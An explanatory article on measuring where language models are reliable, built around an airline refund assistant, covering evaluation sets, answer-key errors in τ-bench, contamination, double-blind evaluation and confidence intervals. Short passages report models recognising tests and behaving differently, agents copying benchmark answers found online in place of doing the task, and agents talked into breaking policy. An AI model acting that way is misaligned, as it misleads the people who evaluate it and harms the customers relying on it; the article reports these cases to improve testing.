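# How evaluation sets, red-teaming and spot checks show where a language model is reliable

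## What it means to know where a language model is reliable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and companies use them in areas such as customer service, programming and legal research. The models are often right, but nobody can prove in advance that they will be, so anyone who wants to rely on one has to test it. An overall grade is little help to a firm that plans to use a model, because the firm needs to know which kinds of request the model handles consistently, which kinds it gets wrong, and how often those kinds come up.

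Suppose an airline has built an assistant on a language model, and it answers questions about refunds and rebooking in 10,000 conversations a day. One passenger wants a refund because the airline moved her flight by four hours, and another wants to keep his return flight after missing the outbound one. The assistant reads the booking and the fare rules and writes a reply, and usually no employee sees it before the passenger does.

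A customer-service chatbot's mistakes can cost money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled, which the airline's policy ruled out. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and he took the matter to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but it lost and had to pay damages.

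### Why testing has to stand in for proof

A language model picks up its abilities from data, not from instructions written by developers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. During training, an algorithm adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model gets better at predicting text. Engineers therefore cannot look up a rule in the model as they could look up the refund rule in an ordinary booking system's code. Researchers cannot even easily predict which tasks a new model will be able to do, according to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

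A model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions. At each step it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the software draws one token using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that output from commercial services varies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces most of this remaining variation to batching. A server processes each question together with others that have just arrived, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Because the hardware rounds these numbers, the order very slightly affects the total. When two tokens are almost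 equally likely, this difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

A proof that a language model is correct would need a precise definition of "correct" and an argument that covers every input. These requirements are a bigger obstacle than random variation, which would not rule out a proof on its own.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible inputs up to n tokens long grows as Vⁿ, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the worst case, a checker that can only query the model from outside needs about that many queries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of one sentence from a passenger. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to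 try. They conclude that verification in practice needs inputs with a tidy formal description, which messages typed into an open chat box don't have.

Partial proofs do exist. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that checks every possible response whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It needs the model's weights and an "oracle", a procedure that decides whether a finished response is acceptable. An oracle for "contains no email address" is easy to write, but nobody has one for "gives this passenger correct and complete advice about her refund".

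This specification problem would remain even if the inputs were few. A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification but, as Amster (2026) observes in *claimcheck*, it doesn't show that the specification captures what its author meant. The airline could state formally that the assistant must never promise more than the fare paid. But most of what the airline means by a good answer (the right rule for this ticket, no misleading omission, wording that a tired person can follow) has never been stated formally.

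### Reliability belongs to a model and a use together

Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system does its job without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not transfer directly to AI agents, meaning models that act through tools, because what counts as failure is ambiguous, the demands are open-ended and the operating conditions keep shifting. That seems right for agents in general, but the airline has only one use in mind. It can write down what it will count as a failure and read its own conversations to see what passengers ask.

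*Reliability* is how consistently a language model gives acceptable outputs on a stated kind of input. *Capability* is whether it can give an acceptable output at all. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the difference with an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice. The agent can give the right answer, since it gave both possible answers, but it does not do so consistently. *Beyond accuracy*, which tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, found the same difference. Several models were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed outright on at least one of three runs, so someone who saw only one good run would have ranked them among the best.

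The *use distribution* is the mix of inputs that a model actually receives in a given use. The *failure rate* is the share of outputs, over a stated distribution of inputs, that fail a stated criterion. A *slice* is a group of inputs that share some property one can state, such as "the passenger has already used part of the ticket". These fit together in a simple sum:

overall failure rate = sum over all slices of (share of inputs in the slice × failure rate in the slice)

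Suppose the airline's conversations fall into three slices with the failure rates below. On the second day a storm has closed a large airport.

| Slice | Failure rate | Ordinary day: conversations | Ordinary day: failures | Storm day: conversations | Storm day: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about refund rules | 0.5% | 7,000 | 35 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Simple rebookings | 2% | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
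| Partly used tickets | 20% | 500 | 100 | 2,500 | 500 |
| All | | 10,000 | 185 (1.85%) | 10,000 | 575 (5.75%) |

The model is the same on both days and does equally well within each slice. Its failure rate tripled because the passengers changed. So the claim "this model is 98% reliable" is incomplete without a stated use.

More than half of the ordinary day's failures also come from one twentieth of the conversations. If the 20% rate holds up on fresh cases, partly used tickets are a *failure region*: a slice on which the model fails markedly more often than elsewhere, and still does when tested again with new inputs. The retest is needed because anyone who sorts a few dozen failures in enough ways will find a group that looks bad by luck. Finding a real region is very useful because the airline can act on it. Rabanser and colleagues compare two equally accurate models, one that fails on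 a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and one that fails on a different set each run. The airline can send partly used tickets to its staff if its model is like the first, but if its model is like the second, there is no particular group of conversations to send.

### The jagged frontier

A language model can fail at easy questions while answering harder ones correctly. People's skills build on each other, so someone who can solve a differential equation can be trusted to add. Language models break this pattern often enough that researchers have a name for it, the "jagged frontier".

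The phrase comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School. On 18 realistic tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task the researchers chose to fall outside those abilities, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. MIT Sloan's account of the work notes that the boundary was not obvious even to highly skilled workers.

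Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a level of difficulty below which language models make no errors. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, and graded every item by how hard people expect it to be. Models of that generation could add numbers of 50 digits or more and still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then get it right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". Accuracy fell as items got harder, but the models made errors even on the easiest items, with the near-exception of GPT-4 on easy science questions. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mostly on items of medium and high difficulty.

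Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of every error that leading models made on simple tasks, after a clean-up of faulty questions. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, find that the frontier models of 2026 still sometimes fail elementary tasks that people solve easily, despite breakthroughs in mathematics, programming and science.

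Human intuition doesn't reliably show where a model will fail either. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding words that meet spelling constraints. The models missed words that people find easy, such as "data", more than 92% of the time, although the words were clearly in their vocabulary. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes such errors as local and opaque, meaning that a model can answer one prompt well and give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one.

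It is less clear why this happens. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies the question using an artificial task small enough to analyse in detail, in which networks had to make a prediction that depended on some simple sums. Networks that learned to make the prediction learned the sums only patchily, which explains part of their failures. If something similar holds in large models, which nobody has shown, success on a hard task would be poor evidence that a model can reliably do the easy steps within it. Whatever the explanation, a model's results in mathematics competitions are little guide to how well it handles partly used tickets, so the airline needs somebody to test it on them.

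### Three tools for three questions

Public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not show where a model is reliable. CSET describes general benchmarks as a way to track models' progress over time rather than to judge whether a model is fit for a particular task.

The airline needs an *evaluation set* to learn how often the assistant passes on cases the airline chooses. An evaluation set is a fixed collection of inputs with a rule for marking each output as acceptable or not. The airline might write 300 passenger questions and have its fares department settle the right answer to each. It can then run the same set on next year's model and compare the results.

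*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model fail. A tester might pose as a passenger, cite a policy that does not exist, and press the assistant for a refund. One success shows that the failure is possible. Even twenty successes in an afternoon reveal almost nothing about how often ordinary passengers would run into it, because the testers were trying to cause it. If the testers find no failures, how reassuring that is depends on how well they searched.

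The airline estimates how often the assistant fails in use with a *spot check*, a review of outputs drawn at random from real use. Staff randomly select 200 of yesterday's 10,000 conversations and mark them. A confidence interval (a range computed so that it covers the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%) shows how far off the estimate may be. A spot check finds errors only after passengers have received the answers.

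### From test results to trust

Suppose the assistant fails 2% of the airline's evaluation set. Sampling error aside, the airline needs four premises to conclude that the assistant will fail in about 2% of real conversations.

1. The tested inputs represent the use.
2. The marking is right.
3. The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
4. Neither the model nor the use has changed since the test.

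Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

Test results may not show how reliable an airline's chatbot is if the test questions differ from the ones passengers ask. This can happen when a storm changes what passengers ask about, or when the test questions are tidy and well spelled but passengers write in fragments from a departure gate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because they leave out the complexity of real tasks.

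Marking errors are more common than one might guess. One widely used test of customer-service agents had 50 airline tasks, but later checking found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Models scored significantly better on those. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reports that, on most of the original benchmarks, most apparent model errors were due to wrong answer keys or bad questions. These faults made models look worse than they were. A lenient marker would make them look better than they are, and the airline would have less reason to notice.

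The third premise can fail for an ordinary reason, such as a test that runs without the live booking system. It can also fail because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. CSET compares this to Volkswagen cars, which behaved differently during emissions tests.

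As for the fourth, the supplier may update the model, or the airline may rewrite its fare rules overnight and make yesterday's correct answer wrong. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals because databases, software interfaces and documents change after a test.

The three tools depend on these premises to different degrees. An evaluation set needs all four. A spot check draws its sample from the use itself, which mostly satisfies the first and third, but it still depends on correct marking and on nothing relevant having changed since the sample was taken. A red-team finding needs the least because it does not measure how often a failure happens. If the marking is right and a passenger could send that message to the current assistant, the failure is real, however rare.

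## Building an evaluation set for a particular task

The people who build an evaluation set largely determine whether it represents how the model will be used and whether answers are marked correctly. At the airline, most of these people come from the fares department.

### From a task to 400 marked cases

The builders start by writing down the task and what counts as a failure. Here the task is to answer passengers' messages about refunds and rebookings. A reply fails if it misstates what the passenger is entitled to, or omits something that would have changed what she did next. A stiff tone is not a failure. A reply that hands the passenger over to staff passes only if the builders decided in advance that the case needs staff. If every hand-over passed, an assistant could get a perfect score by handing over every passenger.

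Next they list the kinds of case. They read a few hundred past conversations, then go through the fare rules looking for situations that those conversations happened not to include. Suppose they end up with eight groups:

- Four groups are questions about refund rules: the airline changed the flight, the passenger cancelled, the passenger wants money back for extras such as seats, or a refund is late.
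- Two are simple rebookings, by choice or after a delay.
- Two are partly used tickets, where the passenger missed the outbound flight or wants to give up the return.

They decide on 50 cases per group, 400 in all. A random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about 20 involving partly used tickets, which is too few to learn much about the group that causes the airline the most trouble.

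Cases can come from logs, experts or synthetic variants. Logs contain the questions passengers really ask, including their misspellings. If the assistant isn't in use yet, the airline can use passengers' conversations with its human staff. The builders should draw conversations at random within each group, since people who choose by hand tend to pick the interesting ones. They should also remove names and booking numbers.

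Experts can write cases that logs rarely contain, such as a ticket to which two rules apply at once, but their cases tend to be tidier than real ones. MLCommons, an industry consortium, explains in its *Robust Assessment Standard* that it built its AILuminate safety benchmark from a list of hazards, descriptions of the users who might raise them, and written guidelines on which answers count as violations. MLCommons also warns that its experts designed the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and that "they are not real prompts".

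A synthetic variant is an existing case with something changed. A language model might reword the message, or a program might move the departure date. Variants take almost no effort to make, but a new date can change the right answer, so somebody has to work it out again. Ten variants of one case also add much less information than ten new cases. The airline therefore takes all 400 cases from logs and keeps the experts' cases and the variants for a separate set.

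Each case then needs its own pass criterion. Here are two, with invented fare rules:

| | Changed flight | Missed outbound flight |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "you moved my flight 4 hrs, do i get my money back or just a voucher" | "missed the flight out this morning, took the train. is my sunday flight home still ok" |
| Booking | Non-refundable fare, paid by card. New departure four hours later than the old one. | Return ticket. The outbound flight left at 07:10 and the message came at 11:40 the same day. |
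| Fare rule | If the airline moves a flight by three hours or more, the passenger may have a full refund on any fare. | The airline cancels the return flight of anyone who misses the outbound one, unless the passenger asks to keep it within 24 hours of the missed departure. |
| The reply must contain | That she can have the full fare back on her card | That he will lose the return flight unless he asks to keep it by 07:10 tomorrow, and how to ask |
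| The reply must not contain | That the fare is non-refundable, or that a voucher is her only choice | That the return flight is safe, or that he has already lost it |

The criterion for the missed flight is strict about the deadline because a reply can be true and still cause the passenger to lose his flight home. For example, "You may need to contact us about your return" would fail. Each case also includes the date of the rule it is based on, so that if the fares department later cuts the 24 hours to 12, someone can find every case whose answer is now wrong.

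Finally, two people mark the same sample of replies without seeing each other's marks. In *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators separately studied 204 failed runs of AI agents that operate a computer and recorded where and why each run went wrong. The annotators agreed on the broad type of error in 94.6% of cases and on the exact step in 85.8%. The team then settled the disagreements to get one answer per case.

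High agreement between markers can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose two markers check the same 100 replies from the assistant. One fails six, the other fails seven, and four replies are on both lists. They agree on 95 of the 100 replies, but on only four of the nine that at least one of them failed. The airline wants to count failures, so it should look at those nine. Often the criterion turns out to be vague, and the builders rewrite it and mark the case again. Sometimes the fare rule itself is vague, and then whoever owns the rule has to decide what it means, or the builders have to drop the case.

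### Representative, challenge and regression sets

The 400 cases form a *representative set*, meaning one whose purpose is to estimate the failure rate in real use. Because the builders took 50 cases from every group, however common the group is, they have to weight the results. Suppose the assistant fails 23 cases, and the groups within each slice are equally common:

| Slice | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real conversations | Contribution to the overall rate |
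|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about refund rules | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% |
| Simple rebookings | 100 | 2 | 2% | 25% | 0.50% |
| Partly used tickets | 100 | 20 | 20% | 5% | 1.00% |
| All | 400 | 23 | 5.75% | 100% | 1.85% |

The estimated failure rate for an ordinary day is 1.85%. The raw 5.75% is the rate for a day when a quarter of passengers ask about partly used tickets, as they did after the storm. Both figures are rough because the counts are so small.

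A *challenge set* contains cases known to be difficult, such as the experts' tickets with two rules, passengers who keep arguing, and messages that mix three questions. Its score is useful for comparing how two versions of the assistant handle hard cases. The score doesn't measure how often passengers encounter failures, because the builders chose the cases for being hard.

A *regression set* consists of past failures that the airline has fixed and wants to keep from recurring. Programmers have long kept such sets for ordinary software. The expected score is 100%, and a single failure is a reason to hold back a new version.

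Merging the three sets produces a meaningless failure rate, because it depends on how many cases each set contains. Suppose the airline adds a challenge set of 100 cases, of which the assistant fails 40, and a regression set of 60, all of which it passes. The merged failure rate is 63 out of 560, or 11%. Next month the experts write another 100 hard cases, and the assistant again fails 40. The rate rises to 103 out of 660, or 16%, only because the experts added hard cases. Neither the assistant nor the passengers have changed. Scoring each set separately avoids this problem and only requires a label on each case.

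### Whether the test measures what its name promises

An evaluation set can have careful cases and correct answers and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Correct refund advice is easier to define than personality, but a test of it can have the same problem. If the airline's test requires replies in a rigid data format, some failures will be formatting mistakes. If the builders paste the booking into the message, the test won't detect failures to look it up.

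*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how well published benchmarks do on this. The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it.

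Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 41% at least partly used constructed tasks. 17% drew any of their items at random from a defined space of tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

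Some of these judgements are uncertain. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when a second reviewer repeated the work on 46 papers, agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. But a figure like 16% would have to be very wrong to change the overall conclusion.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the thing being measured, measure only that, use a representative sample of tasks, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. To illustrate the recommendation on sampling, they describe a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the benchmark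 can't predict how a model does with awkward numbers. An airline would make the same mistake if it built its evaluation set from the worked examples in its staff training manual, because those examples are written to illustrate rules and are tidier than passengers' actual tickets.

### When the answer key is wrong

The nearest published counterpart to the airline's set is τ-bench, the customer-service test in which 24 of the 50 airline tasks turned out to be faulty. The company Sierra released it in 2024. In its airline half, a language model plays a passenger from written instructions. The agent under test talks to this simulated passenger, looks things up in a booking database and changes bookings, and it must follow a policy document. An answer key lists the actions the agent should have taken. Developers of leading models have widely quoted their scores on these tasks.

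Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found those faults by checking every task by hand, and published the corrections. In one task, a passenger complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Another key required charging a passenger for two bags that should have been free. A third accepted only one order of three updates, although the policy allowed others. The audit also found that 31 of the 50 passengers' instructions lacked detail. For example, a passenger might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two cards on file, only one of which the key accepted.

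Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the same tasks before learning of that work and found 25 faulty ones. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two audits agree that 20 tasks are faulty and 21 are sound but disagree about the other nine, so even careful auditors can end up with somewhat different sets of sound tasks.

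Kirgis and colleagues also had two language models look for faulty tasks. One found 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 tasks that the human auditors considered sound. The other found 24 and flagged nine sound tasks. The airline could reasonably use a model to suggest which cases to recheck, as long as a person does the rechecking.

Without the faulty tasks, scores rose by about 18 percentage points on average. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 13 agents, which average about 44% on all 50 tasks, and the best reaches 58.8%. The agents in Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the 26 tasks that passed the Cuadron audit, average about 62%, and the best reaches 83.1%. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Rabanser and colleagues point out that wrong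 answer keys also made agents look overconfident, because correct answers they were sure of were marked wrong.

Dropping tasks could raise scores for a less interesting reason, which is that the remaining ones may simply be easier. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and their automated check looked only at failed runs. A search like that finds keys that reject good answers and overlooks keys that accept bad ones. The corrected version of the benchmark, τ-Bench Verified, is more informative here because Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks and the vague instructions instead of throwing them away. These are their averages over three runs:

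| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% |

All three still improve, so the faulty tasks did understate their ability. The ranking also changes, with GPT-5 moving from last on the faulty tasks to first on the corrected ones. The errors in the answer key hurt some models more than others, so a buyer who relied on the original ranking would have picked the wrong model.

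Anyone who quotes a τ-bench score now has to say which version it comes from. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, says the original tasks carry a warning that they are out of date and direct users to the successor, τ²-bench. Cuadron and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the successor's airline tasks still had the old faults. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranked GPT-5.1 first on the airline tasks on November 20, 2026, with 80.0%. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many companies' models and uses the test mainly to compare the firms that host them, so its table doesn't show which available model is strongest.

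A correct answer key doesn't establish construct validity either. Real passengers push for exceptions, but only some of the τ-bench passengers do. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 sound tasks with a pushy passenger and counted how often each agent gave in and broke the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into a violation on these tasks.

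### Keeping the questions secret

Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. This can happen without cheating, because training data includes much of the public web, where benchmarks are posted. GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is probably contaminated. Bean and colleagues cite a test in which models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind.

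Agents that can browse the web can find a benchmark's answers even if they never saw them in training. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to research factual questions but instead found the benchmark's dataset in a public repository and copied the answers. In a hacking test, other agents found blog posts containing the solutions. In both cases, someone looking only at the scores would have mistaken the copying for skill. People discovered the problem by reading the records of what the agents did.

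The usual protection is to keep items private. The airline is well placed to do this because its 400 cases come from its own conversations and the answers were never published. The questions can still leak during testing, because the airline sends all 400 to the supplier's servers each time it runs the set on a supplier's model. A contract that forbids the supplier from storing or training on them is probably enough for questions about refunds.

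A government institute testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks has long had two unattractive options. It could send its questions to the developer, or the developer could hand over the model's weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that outside testing needs privacy for both parties, and that existing methods were especially poor at protecting the evaluator's privacy.

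In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids the choice (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In these "double-blind" evaluations, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluation organisation AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

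Google supplied the model and the evaluator supplied the prompts. Software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, handled the submission and approval of both parties' inputs. The test then ran inside an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The enclaves were in Google's own cloud, so without this protection the evaluator would have had to trust the company under test.

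Remote attestation lets an outsider check an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains that a secure chip measures the firmware and software loaded into the enclave, then signs the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract. The outsider compares the signed measurements with those of the software they expect. If someone had added a program that copied out the prompts, the measurements wouldn't match, and the evaluator could refuse to go ahead. The guarantee depends on the hardware, and researchers do find ways to make enclaves leak data.

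A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only the old model GPT-2 and part of an open dataset, both of which were public. OpenMined reports that the 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had something real to protect.

However, secrecy makes errors in an evaluation set harder to find. Outsiders found the τ-bench errors because they could read the tasks, the answer keys and the agents' logs. One key required agents to issue a certificate that the policy forbade. If that task had been hidden in an enclave, agents that refused to issue the certificate would have kept failing, and their developers couldn't have objected. Anyone who keeps an evaluation set secret needs another way to check its answer key, such as an outside auditor who sees the questions but doesn't build models.

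### Optimising against a fixed set

Many people who build AI systems would object that even a carefully built evaluation set doesn't stay useful for long. Once the set exists, people improve their systems until the systems do well on it, and the score no longer measures what it did at first. Bean and colleagues accept that this happens to popular benchmarks even when nobody trains on the questions, because researchers keep the techniques that work on that benchmark and drop the others.

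The airline can overestimate its assistant's reliability within a week by testing many versions on the same cases and reporting the best result. Suppose its engineers try 20 versions of the assistant's written instructions, all with a true failure rate of 5%. On 400 randomly drawn cases, each version should fail about 20, give or take four or five by chance. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the luckiest version will fail only about 12, and the engineers will report a failure rate of 3% even though the true rate is still 5%. In practice the effect is smaller, because different versions tend to fail on the same hard cases, but it still makes the chosen version look better than it is.

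The standard remedy is to hold some cases back. The fares department marks a second batch of cases from the logs, which the engineers never see. They tune the assistant on the first batch and run the second only before a release. If the assistant fails 3% of the first batch and 5% of the second, the difference roughly measures how much they have fitted the assistant to the first batch. This works only if the airline rarely runs the second batch. If the engineers keep adjusting the assistant and rerunning the second batch until its cases pass, they are tuning the assistant to that batch too, even if they never read a case.

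Another option is to replace the questions every few months with fresh cases from the airline's logs, which also keeps the set up to date with what passengers ask. Each new batch takes time to mark, and a score from March is no longer directly comparable with one from September. The airline can compare the old and new assistants by running both on the new batch, provided it can still run the old one.

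Rabanser and colleagues go further and recommend benchmarks that generate their tasks from adjustable templates. In the missed-flight case, a program can pick a random departure time, compute the deadline from the 24-hour rule, and produce thousands of versions with known answers. An assistant that had only learned to repeat "07:10 tomorrow" would fail nearly all of them. But the method only tests answers that a program can compute, which leaves out much of what makes a reply good or bad. Engineers can also tune an assistant to a template, though this takes longer than tuning it to fixed tasks.

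The objection is strongest against public leaderboards, where many developers have both the questions and a reason to want a high score. It is weaker against a regression set, which exists so that developers will make the assistant pass those cases. Keeping the same set also makes it easier to compare versions of the assistant than replacing it would, because when two versions answer the same 400 questions, a difference in their scores can't come from one having had easier questions. The airline's supplier has never trained on those questions. The airline's own engineers are the people most likely to optimise against them, and the airline can limit that by leaving the second batch with the fares department.

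## How accurate a measured failure rate is

Suppose the airline wants to replace the model behind its assistant. It runs a candidate, model A, on 400 conversations drawn at random from its logs. Of the replies, 368 pass, so the measured pass rate is 92% and the failure rate is 8%. The true rates may be different, because another sample of 400 could have given a different count and because whoever marked the replies made some mistakes. Testing more conversations reduces the sampling error but not the error from marking mistakes, so a very large test can give a failure rate that is precise but inaccurate.

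### Chance in the choice of cases

Score each pass 1 and each failure 0. If the true pass rate is p, a score lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is then

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

When cases are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get the pass rate divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far a measured rate typically lies from the true one:

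standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The airline doesn't know p, so it uses the measured 0.92. The standard error is then √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Model A's pass rate is therefore 92%, give or take about 2.7 points, and its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 11%. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Reducing the 2.7-point margin to one point would take about 2,800 cases.

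This is textbook statistics, but people who tested language models rarely used it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, November 2024) set out the formulas for language models, and later work builds on that paper or disputes it. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. That assumption fits the airline, which drew its 400 conversations at random. For a benchmark with hand-picked questions, no such population exists, and the error bar doesn't account for any bias in how the questions were chosen.

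The airline's representative set gave a weighted overall failure rate of 1.85%, from 200 questions about refund rules, 100 simple rebookings and 100 partly used tickets. To get the standard error, the airline multiplies each slice's variance by the square of that slice's share of real conversations, adds the three results and takes the square root. The overall rate is then 1.85%, give or take about one point. Partly used tickets cause more than half of the failures but only a seventh of the overall rate's variance, because they make up so little of the traffic. The airline should therefore add refund questions and rebookings to make the overall rate more precise, and partly used tickets to learn more about that slice.

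### Related cases and small groups

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 400 cases come from 100 conversations with four questions each. If the model misreads the booking in one conversation, it may get all four questions wrong, so the fourth question adds little information to the first three.

Suppose each score has variance v and scores in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. If a conversation's four scores were independent, their sum would have a variance of 4v. Correlation adds 0.5v for each of the 12 ordered pairs, which brings the variance to 4v + 6v = 10v. This is 2.5 times as large, so the error is √2.5, or about 1.58, times as large. The airline's error rises from 2.7 points to about 4.2, as if it had tested only 160 independent cases.

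Miller's *clustered standard error* estimates the correlation from the results. It multiplies the deviations from the average for every pair of cases in the same group and adds the products to the ordinary variance. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which makes DROP about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. The correction is worth computing because its size varies so much between tests.

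The formula is also unreliable for small groups when the pass rate is close to 100%. Suppose model A passes 46 of the 50 cases about late refunds. That is 92% again, but the standard error is now 3.8 points, and the formula gives a range from 84.5% to 99.5%. At 49 passes out of 50, the range extends past 100%. At 50 out of 50, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives exactly 100% with no margin of error.

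The formula estimates the scatter from the measured rate, which is unreliable in a small sample. To test how much this matters, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated models whose true pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, generated thousands of small evaluations, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the existing data, also fell short of 95%.

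For a reliable model, the shortfall can be much larger than that average. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate on a group of cases is 98%. A sample of 50 will contain no failures 36% of the time, and the usual interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that would make the measured rate p̂ unsurprising, meaning that p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Because this margin is calculated from p rather than p̂, the interval doesn't shrink to a single point when the sample has no failures. In the example with a true rate of 98%, the Wilson interval contains that rate about 92% of the time. The Bayesian method starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, updates on the results,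 and reports the middle 95% of the updated distribution. For 46 out of 50, it gives nearly the same range as Wilson.

| Passes | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 368 of 400 | 89.3% to 94.7% | 88.9% to 94.3% |
| 46 of 50 | 84.5% to 99.5% | 81.2% to 96.8% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

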